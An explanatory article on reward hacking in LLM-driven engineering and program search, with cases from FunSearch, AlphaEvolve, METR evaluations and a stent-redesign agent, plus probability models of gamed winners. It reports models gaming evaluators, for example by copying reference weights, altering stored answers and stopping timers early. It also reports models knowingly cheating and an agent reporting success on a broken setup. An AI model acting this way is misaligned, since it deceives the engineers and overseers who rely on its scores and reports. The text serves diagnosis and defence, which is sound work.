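# Reward hacking in engineering optimisation driven by language models

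## How an LLM-driven optimiser works and what its score leaves out

Engineering optimisation is the search for a design, program or setting that does a job better than existing ones, such as a lighter bracket, a faster routine or a solar array that collects more energy in a day. Computers have done much of this searching for decades. In recent years, engineers have also used large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, to propose candidates. A separate program scores each proposal, and the model receives the scores before writing the next round.

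The *intended objective* is what the engineer wants the design or program to do in use. A computer cannot search for that directly, so the engineer picks a number to stand in for it, called the *proxy* or score, and supplies an *evaluator*, which is the code, simulator or test bench that computes the number. *Reward hacking*, or gaming, means raising the score in ways that do not serve the intended objective. A *gamed solution* is a candidate whose high score comes from reward hacking, and an *exploit* is the particular gap it uses in the evaluator or the specification. Reward hacking does not require an intention to deceive, because a blind search that keeps whatever scores highest will do it too.

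### One turn of the loop

Google DeepMind's FunSearch is a good system to learn the loop on, because it is simple. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can pick from a many-dimensional grid, three positions along each axis, without any three of them lying on a line. They did not ask the model for the points. They asked it for a short function that gives every point a priority, and fixed code around that function then adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. The score is the size of the resulting set. The first version of the function gives every point the same priority, and from there the cycle runs as follows:

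1. The system draws two earlier programs from a database, favouring short ones with high scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, labelled as versions 0 and 1, and adds the empty header of a version 2. The model writes the missing function.
3. The evaluator runs the new program on a set of inputs, within limits on time and memory, and combines the results into one score, for instance their mean.
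4. The system throws away programs that crash, overrun or return invalid output. The others enter the database with their scores and can appear in later prompts.

FunSearch repeated this loop about a million times. It kept several separate populations of programs so that the database wouldn't fill with variants of one idea. Periodically, it deleted the worse half of the populations and restarted each from a good program in one of the surviving populations. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known.

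The evaluator ranks the good candidates and filters out the model's many plausible but wrong ideas, but it can only catch the errors it checks for.

### Three forms of the loop

AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, keeps the evolutionary cycle but works on larger programs. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of it on 67 mathematical problems. According to the paper, FunSearch evolves a single Python function of ten or twenty lines, whereas AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any language, needs thousands of samples instead of millions, and can wait hours for an evaluation. In most of the experiments, the evolving program was itself a search routine. It had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it could, and its score was that object's score. One call to the model can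 therefore lead to millions of quick trials against the same scoring rule.

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) arranges its candidates as a tree. At each step, as Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe it, the system picks one existing program, shows the model its code and score, and adds the rewritten program as a child. It picks the program *u* with the highest value of

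rank(*u*) + *c* · (1/|*T*|) · √*N* / (1 + *V*(*u*)).

Here rank(*u*) is a score based on the program's standing among all candidates so far, |*T*| is the number of candidates in the tree, and *c* is a constant, which the team set to 1. *V*(*u*) starts at one and rises by one whenever the search adds a descendant of *u*, and *N* is the sum of these counts over the whole tree. The first term favours programs that already score well. The second favours programs the search has not yet built on much, so the search gradually moves away from a stalled line of work and can return to any older candidate. Because the formula uses ranks, a program with an absurdly high score is favoured no more than one with a narrow lead, but a gamed program that ranks first is still favoured over the others when the search chooses what to build on next. Scores typically stopped rising after 300 to 1,000 candidates.

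In the third form, the model works as an agent, with tools and a long memory of the session, on problems where each evaluation takes a lot of computing time. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a small tube of zigzag struts that holds a blood vessel open, using at most 15 simulations of about two hours each. The agent writes design files that can set about 1,650 values of the stent's geometry. It can check a file without using up one of the 15 simulations, and after each simulation it analyses the complete strain fields with its own code. A separate script, which the team calls the judge, scores each design against an objective and limits fixed in advance. The agent lowered the objective, a measure of strain in the bends of the struts, by 32%.

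In most such systems the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed throughout, as they did in FunSearch. The improvement comes from selecting what to keep and show to the model again. The stent project ran only 15 simulations, so there was less to select from and the model's reading of the results mattered more. Three quarters of the stent's gain came from the first three designs. Other projects do train the model inside the loop, and that training can teach the model to game the score. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which describes a model for machine-learning engineering, reports that during training smaller models would take the sample answer file supplied with a task, shuffle it at random and submit it.

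When the model's weights are fixed, a gamed solution still spreads because its high score leads the system to show it to the model as an example to improve on, and its descendants inherit the exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single candidate with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst run on a scheduling problem, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit.

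### A bracket that scores well and breaks

In an invented example, an engineer wants a lighter aluminium bracket that will still carry its load. The current one weighs 400 g. The score is the number of grams saved, but it drops to zero if the stress exceeds 150 megapascals (MPa) at any of three measured points. The engineer chose these points because the current bracket is most heavily stressed near them. The alloy breaks at about 310 MPa.

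| Candidate | Mass | Highest of the three readings | Highest stress anywhere | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bracket | 400 g | 120 MPa | 125 MPa | 0 |
| Thinner all over | 340 g | 141 MPa | 147 MPa | 60 |
| Thick at the three points, with a thin neck between two of them | 260 g | 105 MPa | 520 MPa | 140 |

The third candidate wins easily but fails the first time anyone loads it fully. Its readings look safer than those of the sound design. The evaluator did not malfunction, and running it again would give the same 140. The three points were a sensible choice for brackets shaped like the old one, but the search moved on to different shapes.

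Georgiev and colleagues found the same behaviour in mathematics. Some of their problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can check this only at a finite number of points. AlphaEvolve exploited gaps like this in the checks, which they call a "cheating phenomenon".

Many researchers call this *specification gaming*, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats as another name for reward hacking. It is also a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

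The engineer could have written a better score for this bracket, but it is much easier to see which rule was missing once the neck has appeared. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions.

### The same surprise before language models

Evolutionary algorithms, which copy, vary and select candidate designs, produced solutions that gamed their scores long before LLMs. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. They sorted these into four groups: scores that did not capture what the experimenter wanted, bugs that the search exposed and used, results better than anyone expected, and results that resembled living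 nature. They judged the first group to be probably the most common kind of surprise in such searches.

The sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, collects 26 accounts from across machine learning, covering work by more than 100 researchers. Sixteen of the accounts had not appeared in print before. Some concern LLMs, and Dharna and colleagues conclude that these models' broad knowledge has not solved the problem and can make it worse. The stories in both collections were chosen for being striking, so they can't be used to estimate how often a search goes wrong. They do show that gaming occurs under very different search methods, so it is hard to blame on any one method.

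### Where the gap can lie

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking by whether the reward or the environment in which the candidate earns it needs repair, though they note that the boundary is fuzzy. For engineering work, it helps to split the environment into the simulator or test that produces a measurement and the software that turns the measurement into a recorded score. A fault in the reward, the simulator or test, or the scoring software could let the bracket's thin neck go undetected. The reward's written rule might mention only three points on the bracket. Even if the rule covers the whole bracket, the simulation might be too coarse to resolve the neck. The simulation might also crash on the neck, and the scoring script might treat the missing result as zero stress.

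An optimiser works to the objective as written, so its designs can be impractical in ways the objective leaves out. Among the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected is an evolved lens system that beat earlier, supposedly optimal designs by a factor of two. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In another, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve legs and walk, but got tall rigid bodies that fell over. Dharna and colleagues recount a case on real machinery, in which a learned controller for a fusion reactor held the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. The objective didn't include mechanical strain, and the physicists, though impressed, asked the team never to do it again because the strain might break the machine.

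Even a careful objective leaves something out. The stent's score is the 90th percentile of the strain in its 60 bends, so it doesn't measure how far the strain in the worst six exceeds that level. Starostina and colleagues knew this and examined the most strained bend separately.

**The simulator or test.** In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design control software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. The objective, low stress, was reasonable, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. According to Lehman and colleagues, the evolved software produced forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a landing with no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

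Physical tests have gaps too. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was meant to design a circuit that oscillates steadily at 25 kilohertz. The best circuit scored almost perfectly but did not oscillate stably. It had become a radio receiver and was amplifying signals from nearby computers. Those signals happened to look steady during the two milliseconds of each measurement.

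Some gaps are known from the start, so engineers at least know where to look for problems. The stent simulation leaves out the crimping of the stent onto its balloon, the accumulation of damage in the metal, and the blood vessel itself, because a fuller simulation takes 17 to 39 hours. Some cases involve both a missing rule and missing physics. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) reports that ERA produced levitating solar panels, since no rule required supports and the simulator modelled only light.

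A candidate can score well by exploiting a flaw in the software that records the result. An older experiment scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. Lehman and colleagues report that one evolved program deleted the files, after which the scoring code gave full marks to that program and all its competitors. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the candidates were rules for deciding which stored data an LLM should keep when memory is short. The evaluator never checked that the list of kept items matched the memory allowance, and an evolved program exploited that. The researchers added the check, corrected the programs and ran the test again. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* describes a network-planning task whose simulator took prices from data in the submitted plan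 instead of from the real network, so a plan could pass its checks at a fraction of its true cost. Re-running the plan gives the same false cost, so the error can be found only by comparing the plan with the real network.

This third place matters more when the candidates are programs, because a program runs on the same computer as the code that scores it. Alexander Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that code written by an LLM and then executed is probably more prone to gaming than more restricted kinds of candidate. Over time the team saw programs that returned complex numbers to scoring code written for ordinary ones, and programs that altered their own input. The search also produced code that found the reference answer in memory and changed it to something easier to match. Anyone can verify the record cap set without trusting that software, by using a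 few lines of their own code to test its 512 points for three in a line, but there is no such easy check for a stent or a bracket.

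## Telling a gamed score from a hallucination, overfitting or an honest error

A design can get the best score in a search and then fail in use even if the score wasn't gamed. The model may have reported a test that never ran, the gain may be real but limited to the tested cases, or the measurement may have been noisy. Each fault needs a different fix, so it helps to identify the fault before changing the search.

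The most important distinction is between a hallucination and a gamed score. A *hallucination* is output that states or assumes something false, or something that the input, the evidence or the tools' results do not support. If a model writes that a bracket can carry five kilonewtons when nobody has tested or simulated it, the figure is a hallucination. A gamed score is a real measurement produced by the evaluator, but it does not track what the engineer wanted. For example, the thin-necked bracket did save 140 grams, and stress was low at its three measured points.

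Repeating the evaluation exposes many hallucinations, because the rerun does not produce the claimed number, but it reproduces a gamed score. Selection also favours gamed scores but not hallucinated claims. Suppose that, of 1,000 candidate programs, 100 come with a false claim of a large speed-up and one stops the timer early. The evaluator ignores the claims and times every program, so the 100 rank by their real speed. The program that stops the timer early ranks first, and the model receives it as an example for the next round.

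This only works if the loop ranks candidates by the number the evaluator returns. If an LLM judge grades the agent's written summary instead, a hallucinated claim in the summary raises the score and becomes an exploit, because the search will then favour summaries with false claims.

*Overfitting* is a real and correctly measured improvement on the tested cases that does not carry over to others. An *honest error* is a mistake or accident in measuring, coding or reporting, such as timing a candidate while the computer is busy with something else. It does not depend on any trick in the candidate.

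### What counts as a hallucination in an agent

The word "hallucination" first described text that departs from the facts or from the model's input. An agent often acts on what it hallucinates. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinated actions as those unfaithful to the task's instructions, the session's history or what the agent currently observes. In one of its cases, an office agent has to message two people about their passwords. Its click on the second person's name fails, so the first person's chat stays open. The agent assumes that it has switched chats and sends the second person's message to the first. An agent in a design loop can make the same mistake by assuming that a simulation finished and reporting a stress that the solver never computed.

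Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as one kind of wrong action. An agent that picks an unsuitable alloy because it knows little about corrosion has made a mistake without inventing anything.

A survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, sorts agent hallucinations into five types by where they arise: reasoning, carrying out actions, perception, memory, or communication between agents. It emphasises that errors spread from one step to the next. A false entry in an agent's notes can shape everything the agent does afterwards, and the final report may match the notes even though both are wrong. Anyone checking a suspicious figure therefore has to trace it back to a tool's output.

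Both definitions are too broad for diagnosing a score. The *MIRAGE-Bench* definition includes actions that violate the task's goals or exceed its constraints, which would cover many gamed solutions, and the survey's definition covers many kinds of "erroneous operations". A more useful test is whether the evidence available at the time supported the statement.

### Five questions, in order

The cheap checks come first, and the later answers mean little without the earlier ones.

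1. Did the evaluator measure this score? Look for the evaluator's own record of the run and ignore the agent's account of it. If an agent reports a number that no tool produced, the number is a hallucination.
2. Does the score reproduce? Run the same evaluator on the same candidate several times, and run the old design alongside it. If the lead disappears, it was probably noise.
3. Does the lead survive a corrected evaluator? Close the suspected gap and score both the candidate and the old design again. If the candidate's lead disappears because it depended on the gap, the candidate is a gamed solution.
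4. Does the lead carry over to new cases? If it holds on the tested cases under a sound evaluator but not on others, the search has overfitted.
5. Does the problem grow with more search? Compare early and late winners under the original and the corrected evaluator. If the two scores drift apart, the search is feeding on the fault.

Starostina and colleagues found that solving the same stent model again misses a source of noise, because each new design gets a new mesh, the grid of small elements on which the solver computes the strains. To measure this noise, they rebuilt four designs with struts 0.001 millimetres thinner. They expected this to lower the strain score by about 0.0002, but all four scores rose, by 0.0008 to 0.0031. The four designs had been the best of their campaigns, and the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck. One rebuilt design also broke a limit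 that it had met before. The team took 0.004 as the noise of a rebuild, about 2.5% of the original stent's score, so the 32% improvement was far too large to be noise. For a program, the equivalent of a rebuild is to recompile it and time it in a new process, preferably on another day.

The third question requires scoring the old design too, because an evaluator can give wrong scores and still show which candidate is better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which the proxy reward *R̂* equals the true reward *R* plus a constant *c*. Every score is then wrong by the same amount, but the proxy still ranks the candidates correctly. For example, if a clock reads two milliseconds low for every program, the reported speed-up will be slightly wrong, but the fastest program will still rank first.

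Correcting the evaluator can also change a result substantially. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

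A solution can fail a stricter test without having gamed the original one. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) notes that an agent METR ran on a small set of real software tasks often wrote code that passed all the test cases but very rarely passed manual review. A reviewer can reject code for being incomplete or hard to maintain even if it passed every test by doing what the test was meant to check. The tests were too lenient, but calling the code gamed would require showing that it passed because of that leniency.

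For the fifth question, Wahi subtracts the true performance from the proxy score before and after the optimisation, provided both use the same scale. A difference that existed at the start is a fault of the evaluator, and if it grew, the optimisation amplified it. In a production system that Wahi describes, a change to the prompt raised the share of explanations that an LLM judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

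### Four reports of a program four times faster

Imagine four separate reports, each of which announces that a new program does in 20 milliseconds what the old one did in 80.

In the fabricated report, the agent ran out of time before testing the program and filled in the figure it expected. In the mistimed report, the program hands its work to a background process and returns immediately, so the clock stops before the work is done. In the third report, the program really is four times faster on lists of exactly 1,024 items, the only size in the test, but barely faster on any other size. In the last report, the old program normally takes about 20 milliseconds, as the new one does, but the evaluator timed it once, while a backup was slowing the machine down.

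| Report | Evaluator's record of the timing | Speed-up when repeated | Speed-up with a corrected clock | Speed-up at other sizes | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | None | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.0× | Hallucination |
| Mistimed | 80 to 20 ms | 4.0× | 1.0× | 1.0× | Gamed score |
| True at one size | 80 to 20 ms | 4.0× | 4.0× | 1.1× | Overfitting |
| Timing noise | 80 to 20 ms | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.0× | Honest error |

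A repeat run refutes both a fabricated result and a noisy one, so the only way to tell them apart is to look for a record of the original run, which the fabricated result lacks. A program that scores well because the timer stops too early passes every repeat run, but fails once the timer runs until the output is finished.

More search makes three of the four problems worse. Descendants of the mistimed program can return earlier and earlier, until the evaluator reports an 80-fold speed-up for a program that is no faster. Further search at 1,024 items can widen the difference between that size and the rest. If the evaluator times each candidate only once, the luckiest of 10,000 timings will look better than the luckiest of ten, although timing the winner again removes that advantage. Growth with more search therefore doesn't prove gaming on its own, so the fifth question has to come after the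 others.

The repairs also differ. For the fabricated report, the engineer should make the loop take its figures directly from the evaluator. For the mistimed program, the engineer should correct the clock and rescore every stored program, since the winner's descendants will have inherited the trick. To deal with noise, the engineer should time the programs more often, alternating between old and new. The program that is fast at one size may need no repair if its users only sort lists of 1,024 items, but otherwise the test should include more sizes.

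### When the categories mix

Real cases can be harder to classify, particularly when the model also builds the evaluator. People wrote the simulation set-up in the stent redesign, but Starostina and colleagues ran a separate test in which LLMs had to write it. Six LLMs, in twenty sessions, received a plain-language description of a metal bar whose width varies along its length. They had to make the bar strain as little as possible when pulled, without using more metal or reducing the pulling force. The models wrote the solver's input, the script that reads the results, the objective and the limits. The correct answer is a bar of uniform width, so the team could tell whether a study had worked.

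Between them, GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 set up a study of the actual task in ten of their eleven sessions and found the best bar in nine of those ten. The weakest model, Qwen 3.5, set up such a study in only one of its nine sessions. In five others, it never got the starting design to run, in three cases partly because of how the tool passed on the solver's error messages. In the remaining three, it accepted a set-up that ran but measured something else, and reported success. One of these set-ups used a material that springs back instead of deforming permanently, another had a pulling force of zero, and the third produced no strain.

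These three sessions are best classed as hallucinations. The solver computed numbers, but they did not support the claim that the study had worked. Running the set-up again would give the same output, so the second question would not reveal the error. The first question would reveal it if the engineer asks whether the evaluator measured the quantity in the report, not just whether it measured something.

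The same faulty set-up could become an exploit. The task rewards low strain, so a set-up that produces no strain gives every bar a perfect result. This test did not choose between set-ups by their scores, but a search that did would select the one without strain, even if the model had written it by mistake.

A hallucination can also look like tampering. In another of the team's tests, on a single bend of the stent, a second copy of Qwen 3.5 acted as a critic and wrongly objected to the formula for the metal's volume, which was exact. The working agent accepted the objection, edited the study's protocol and left the study. An engineer who saw only the edited file might suspect the agent of changing the rules to get a better score, but the session's record suggests that it acted on a mistaken belief. Write-protecting the protocol would have prevented the edit in either case.

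Some wrong models give the right answer on the test. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, study LLMs that turn a written planning problem into a mathematical model and then into code for a solver. Earlier work mostly judged such systems by whether the solver's best value matched a reference answer. Li and colleagues had experts label 6,292 outputs from real LLMs, and for some of the LLMs up to 31.1% of the outputs that matched the reference still misstated the problem. They call these errors hallucinations and sort them into 83 types in four families:

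- errors in the objective, such as a reversed sign that turns minimising into maximising;
- errors in the variables, such as allowing fractions where the problem needs whole numbers;
- errors in the constraints, such as "at most two" in place of "exactly two";
- errors in the implementation, such as a rule that appears in the mathematics but not in the code.

A wrong model can still produce the right answer. Suppose a depot must send out exactly two vans every day at the lowest cost, but an LLM writes the constraint as "at most two". On the test day there are enough parcels to fill two vans, so the correct and faulty models give the same plan and the same cost. On a quiet day, the faulty model's plan sends only one van and breaks the rule. Rerunning the test day will never reveal the error, but testing a quiet day will, and so will checking the constraints against the description. The *OptArgus*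 system does the latter with several LLM agents, each specialising in one family of errors. They check whether the mathematical model matches the description and whether the code matches the mathematical model.

Whether selection promotes such an error depends on the score. If the score is agreement with the reference answer, the faulty model ties with the correct one on the test day, and selection does nothing to remove it. If the score is the reported cost, the faulty model has an advantage. Let *F* be the set of plans that the real rules allow and *F′* the larger set that remains after someone loosens a rule. Every plan in *F* is also in *F′*, so

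min over *F′* of the cost ≤ min over *F* of the cost.

A model with a loosened rule can never have a worse optimum than the correct model, and sometimes has a better one. A search that keeps the lowest reported cost will therefore favour models with missing rules, so an omission that began as a hallucination spreads as a gamed solution.

Sometimes the test itself is unreasonable. *EvilGenie*, a set of programming problems for measuring reward hacking, includes nine problems classed as ambiguous. Some of their tests accept only one of several valid answers, chosen arbitrarily, and others contradict the problem statement. An honest program is unlikely to pass such a test, and *EvilGenie* (2025) reports much higher rates of gaming on these problems. Writing the expected answers into the program is still gaming, but the test should be fixed first, because otherwise the search will reject honest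 programs and keep gamed ones.

### Whether reward hacking requires intent

Researchers disagree about what one can infer about a model from a gamed score. METR's 2025 progress report attributes the reward hacking in its evaluations to misalignment, meaning that the models pursued something other than what their users wanted. METR monitored the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and concluded that the models knew that cheating went against users' intentions and did it anyway.

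*Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on its general set of tasks, but in over 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. One RE-Bench task is to speed up a script that trains a language model. The score depends on the running time and on whether the resulting weights are close to a reference copy, so a program can skip the training and copy the reference. In a small independent replication with OpenAI's o3, an LLM judge marked all ten runs as gamed. Telling the model that it could not just copy the reference made no difference, which makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely. Warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the number to three in ten.

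*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also argues that much of this behaviour is deliberate. In its game-based tests, models stated the rules in their reasoning before breaking them and explicitly dismissed legitimate alternatives. A model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. The reasoning is better evidence of intent than the repetition, which can occur without any plan to cheat. A model tends to continue whatever has worked so far in its session, and in an evolutionary search the prompt may contain an inherited exploit.

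On the other side, Wahi argues that selection is enough, because a search that keeps high scorers will concentrate the evaluator's errors even if the optimiser doesn't understand them. The evolved programs and creatures from before language models support this, since blind variation produced them. Dharna and colleagues describe a more recent case from the computer game NetHack, in which a learning agent had to reach a character called the Oracle. It learned to eat a certain mould, which made every monster on the screen change appearance at random. Sooner or later a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, but nothing in the account requires the agent to have known that it was cheating.

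Research on training suggests that reward hacking can depend on both optimisation pressure and a model's understanding of its evaluator. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that an imperfect reward and enough optimisation pressure can produce reward hacking in otherwise well-behaved models. It also reports unrequested hacks in 1.2% of the training examples written by a leading model. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested whether models understood their evaluator, such as whether it would accept a wrong solution. In its test environment, visible gaming appeared only in models that had this understanding, but safety training could partly keep a model from acting on it. An LLM may therefore need to understand an evaluator to game it in a single attempt, but a search over thousands of attempts can find the same flaw in the evaluator by accident.

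Much of the dispute disappears when we separate why a gamed candidate appeared from why it won. METR's evidence concerns the first question and Wahi's argument the second. An engineer can investigate both by sampling a few hundred proposals from the model before any selection and counting how many contain an exploit. If a third of them do, the model tends to game this task. If only one in 500 does, but most of the top 50 programs share that exploit, selection is the main reason it is so common among them.

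The two explanations call for different remedies. If the model knowingly exploits the evaluator, it makes sense to change the instructions or the model and to monitor its reasoning. The engineer should also distrust the model's other statements about that run, including its explanation of why the winning candidate works. If selection is responsible, the score can be gamed even when the log shows no bad intent, and the remedy is to repair the evaluator and rescore the candidates.

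Results from a benchmark of AI agents using tools indicate that choosing a different model or hardening the test environment can reduce exploits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3 further trained by reinforcement learning. *Every Model Cheats* reports that hardening the environment reduced exploits on the same benchmark by 87.7%.

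Someone running a search, though, should give priority to the evaluator. Three in ten runs were still gamed with the disqualification warning in place. If each run has a 30% chance of being gamed, the chance that ten independent runs are all honest is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. In the other 97% of cases, at least one candidate is gamed, and a search that keeps the highest score will choose it if its exploit scores better than honest work.

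## Judging how much search a score can bear

With the same evaluator, a search that tries ten thousand candidates is far more likely than one that tries ten to pick a winner that exploits errors in the score. *Search pressure* is how strongly a search selects candidates for their score, for instance how many it tries before keeping the best. Higher pressure finds better designs but also larger errors in the score. Simple probability gives a rough idea of when the errors start to outweigh the improvements in design.

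### Why the winner is worth less than its score

Write a candidate's score as

*S* = *V* + *E*,

where *V* is its true value, meaning how well it serves the intended objective, and *E* is the evaluator's error on that candidate. Suppose at first that no candidate contains an exploit. *V* and *E* are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero, so an average candidate has a true value of zero. What is a candidate with score *s* worth on average?

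Let *k* = var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*)), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. Now take the true value and subtract *k* times the score. What remains, *V* − *kS*, has no covariance with the score:

cov(*V* − *kS*, *S*) = var(*V*) − *k*(var(*V*) + var(*E*)) = 0.

For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so the remainder averages zero at every score. Writing E[ ] for an average, this gives

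E[*V* | *S* = *s*] = *s* · var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*)).

If both variances are 1, a candidate's expected true value is half its score, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer among 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6 on average and has a true value of about 2.3. The top scorer among ten scores about 2.2 and has a true value of about 1.1. Going from ten candidates to 1,000 therefore roughly doubles both the winner's true value and the overestimate.

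*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much.

Only errors that differ between candidates do this. The constant offset in Wahi's example has no variance, so *k* is 1 and the search loses nothing. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random errors. If *E* is pure timing noise, averaging four timings of each program cuts the variance of *E* to 0.25, and the best of 1,000 is then worth about 2.9 instead of 2.3.

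In this model, more search never does harm. The engineer should expect the winning design to perform worse than its score, but the best of 1,000 designs is still better, on average, than the best of ten.

### What a few exploits do to the winner

Now suppose that 1% of candidates use an exploit that outscores every legitimate candidate. The probability that none of the *n* candidates uses one is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of a gamed winner is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If a gamed candidate is worth zero, the same as an average one, the winner's expected value is 0.99ⁿ times the value of the best legitimate candidate.

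| Candidates tried | Winner's true value without exploits | Chance that the winner is gamed | Winner's true value with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 10% | 0.98 |
| 23 | 1.36 | 21% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 63% | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

The winner's true value peaks at about 23 candidates and then falls, while the winning score keeps rising. If gamed candidates are worse than average, like the bracket that breaks, the last column ends below zero.

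At an exploit rate of *p*, a gamed winner becomes more likely than not after about 0.69/*p* candidates, which is 69 candidates at a rate of 1% and about 6,900 at one in 10,000. The stent project had 15 candidates, so a 1% rate would mean a 14% risk. FunSearch tried roughly a million, and an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 is almost certain to turn up among that many independent candidates.

### Heavy-tailed errors

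The two calculations give opposite advice about long searches because their errors differ at the extremes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows the effect of this difference for a class of distributions. An error is light-tailed if very large values become rare at least exponentially fast, as with the normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly.

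Their theorem on selection assumes that *V* and *E* are independent and adds three conditions:

- *V* has a finite mean.
- *E* is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. For two independent errors, P(*E*₁ + *E*₂ > *x*) / P(*E* > *x*) approaches 2 as *x* grows, so a very large total almost always comes from one huge error rather than two moderate ones.
- The tail of *V* is sufficiently thinner: for some *q* > 1, *t*^*q* · P(*V* > *t*) / P(*E* > *t*) approaches 0 as *t* grows.

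Then E[*V* | *V* + *E* ≥ *t*] approaches E[*V*] as the threshold *t* goes to infinity, so candidates with extreme scores are worth no more on average than candidates picked at random. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if *V* and *E* are independent, *V* has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(*E* > *t* + 1) / P(*E* > *t*) approaches 0, then the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

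A speed-up score can have a heavy tail because it divides the old running time by the measured one. If a fault stops the clock after 0.01 milliseconds, a program that replaces an 80-millisecond one gets a speed-up of 8,000. Scoring the milliseconds saved instead would cap the error at 80, but that program would still rank first. Rescaling the score to make its tail lighter therefore doesn't help a search that keeps only the top-scoring program.

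The theorem describes a limit that no finite search reaches. Many engineering scores are also bounded. For example, the weight saved on a 400-gram bracket can't exceed 400 grams. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded quantity can't strictly have a heavy tail, but they treat it as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. An engineer can therefore use the theorem to identify what sort of error to worry about, but not to decide whether 1,000 candidates are too many.

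The assumption most likely to fail is that the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example with light-tailed errors that average zero at every true value, but are large for middling candidates (*V* between −1 and 1) and absent for all others. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling candidates, so raising the threshold can't push the expected true value past 1.

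The best-known measurement of true value rising and then falling is *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), Gao and colleagues optimised a language model against a reward model, a learned scorer, trained on a "gold standard" reward. Performance on the gold standard rose and then fell, and this pattern was less pronounced for reward models that were larger or had more training data. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, so they suspect that the decline comes from dependence between error and true value.

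### Can a score be safe under any amount of search?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe however hard one optimises it. They work with a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and with its value *J*, the total reward it earns on average. Two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

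*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′),

so that a move which looks like an improvement under one reward makes things worse under the other. Otherwise they are unhackable.

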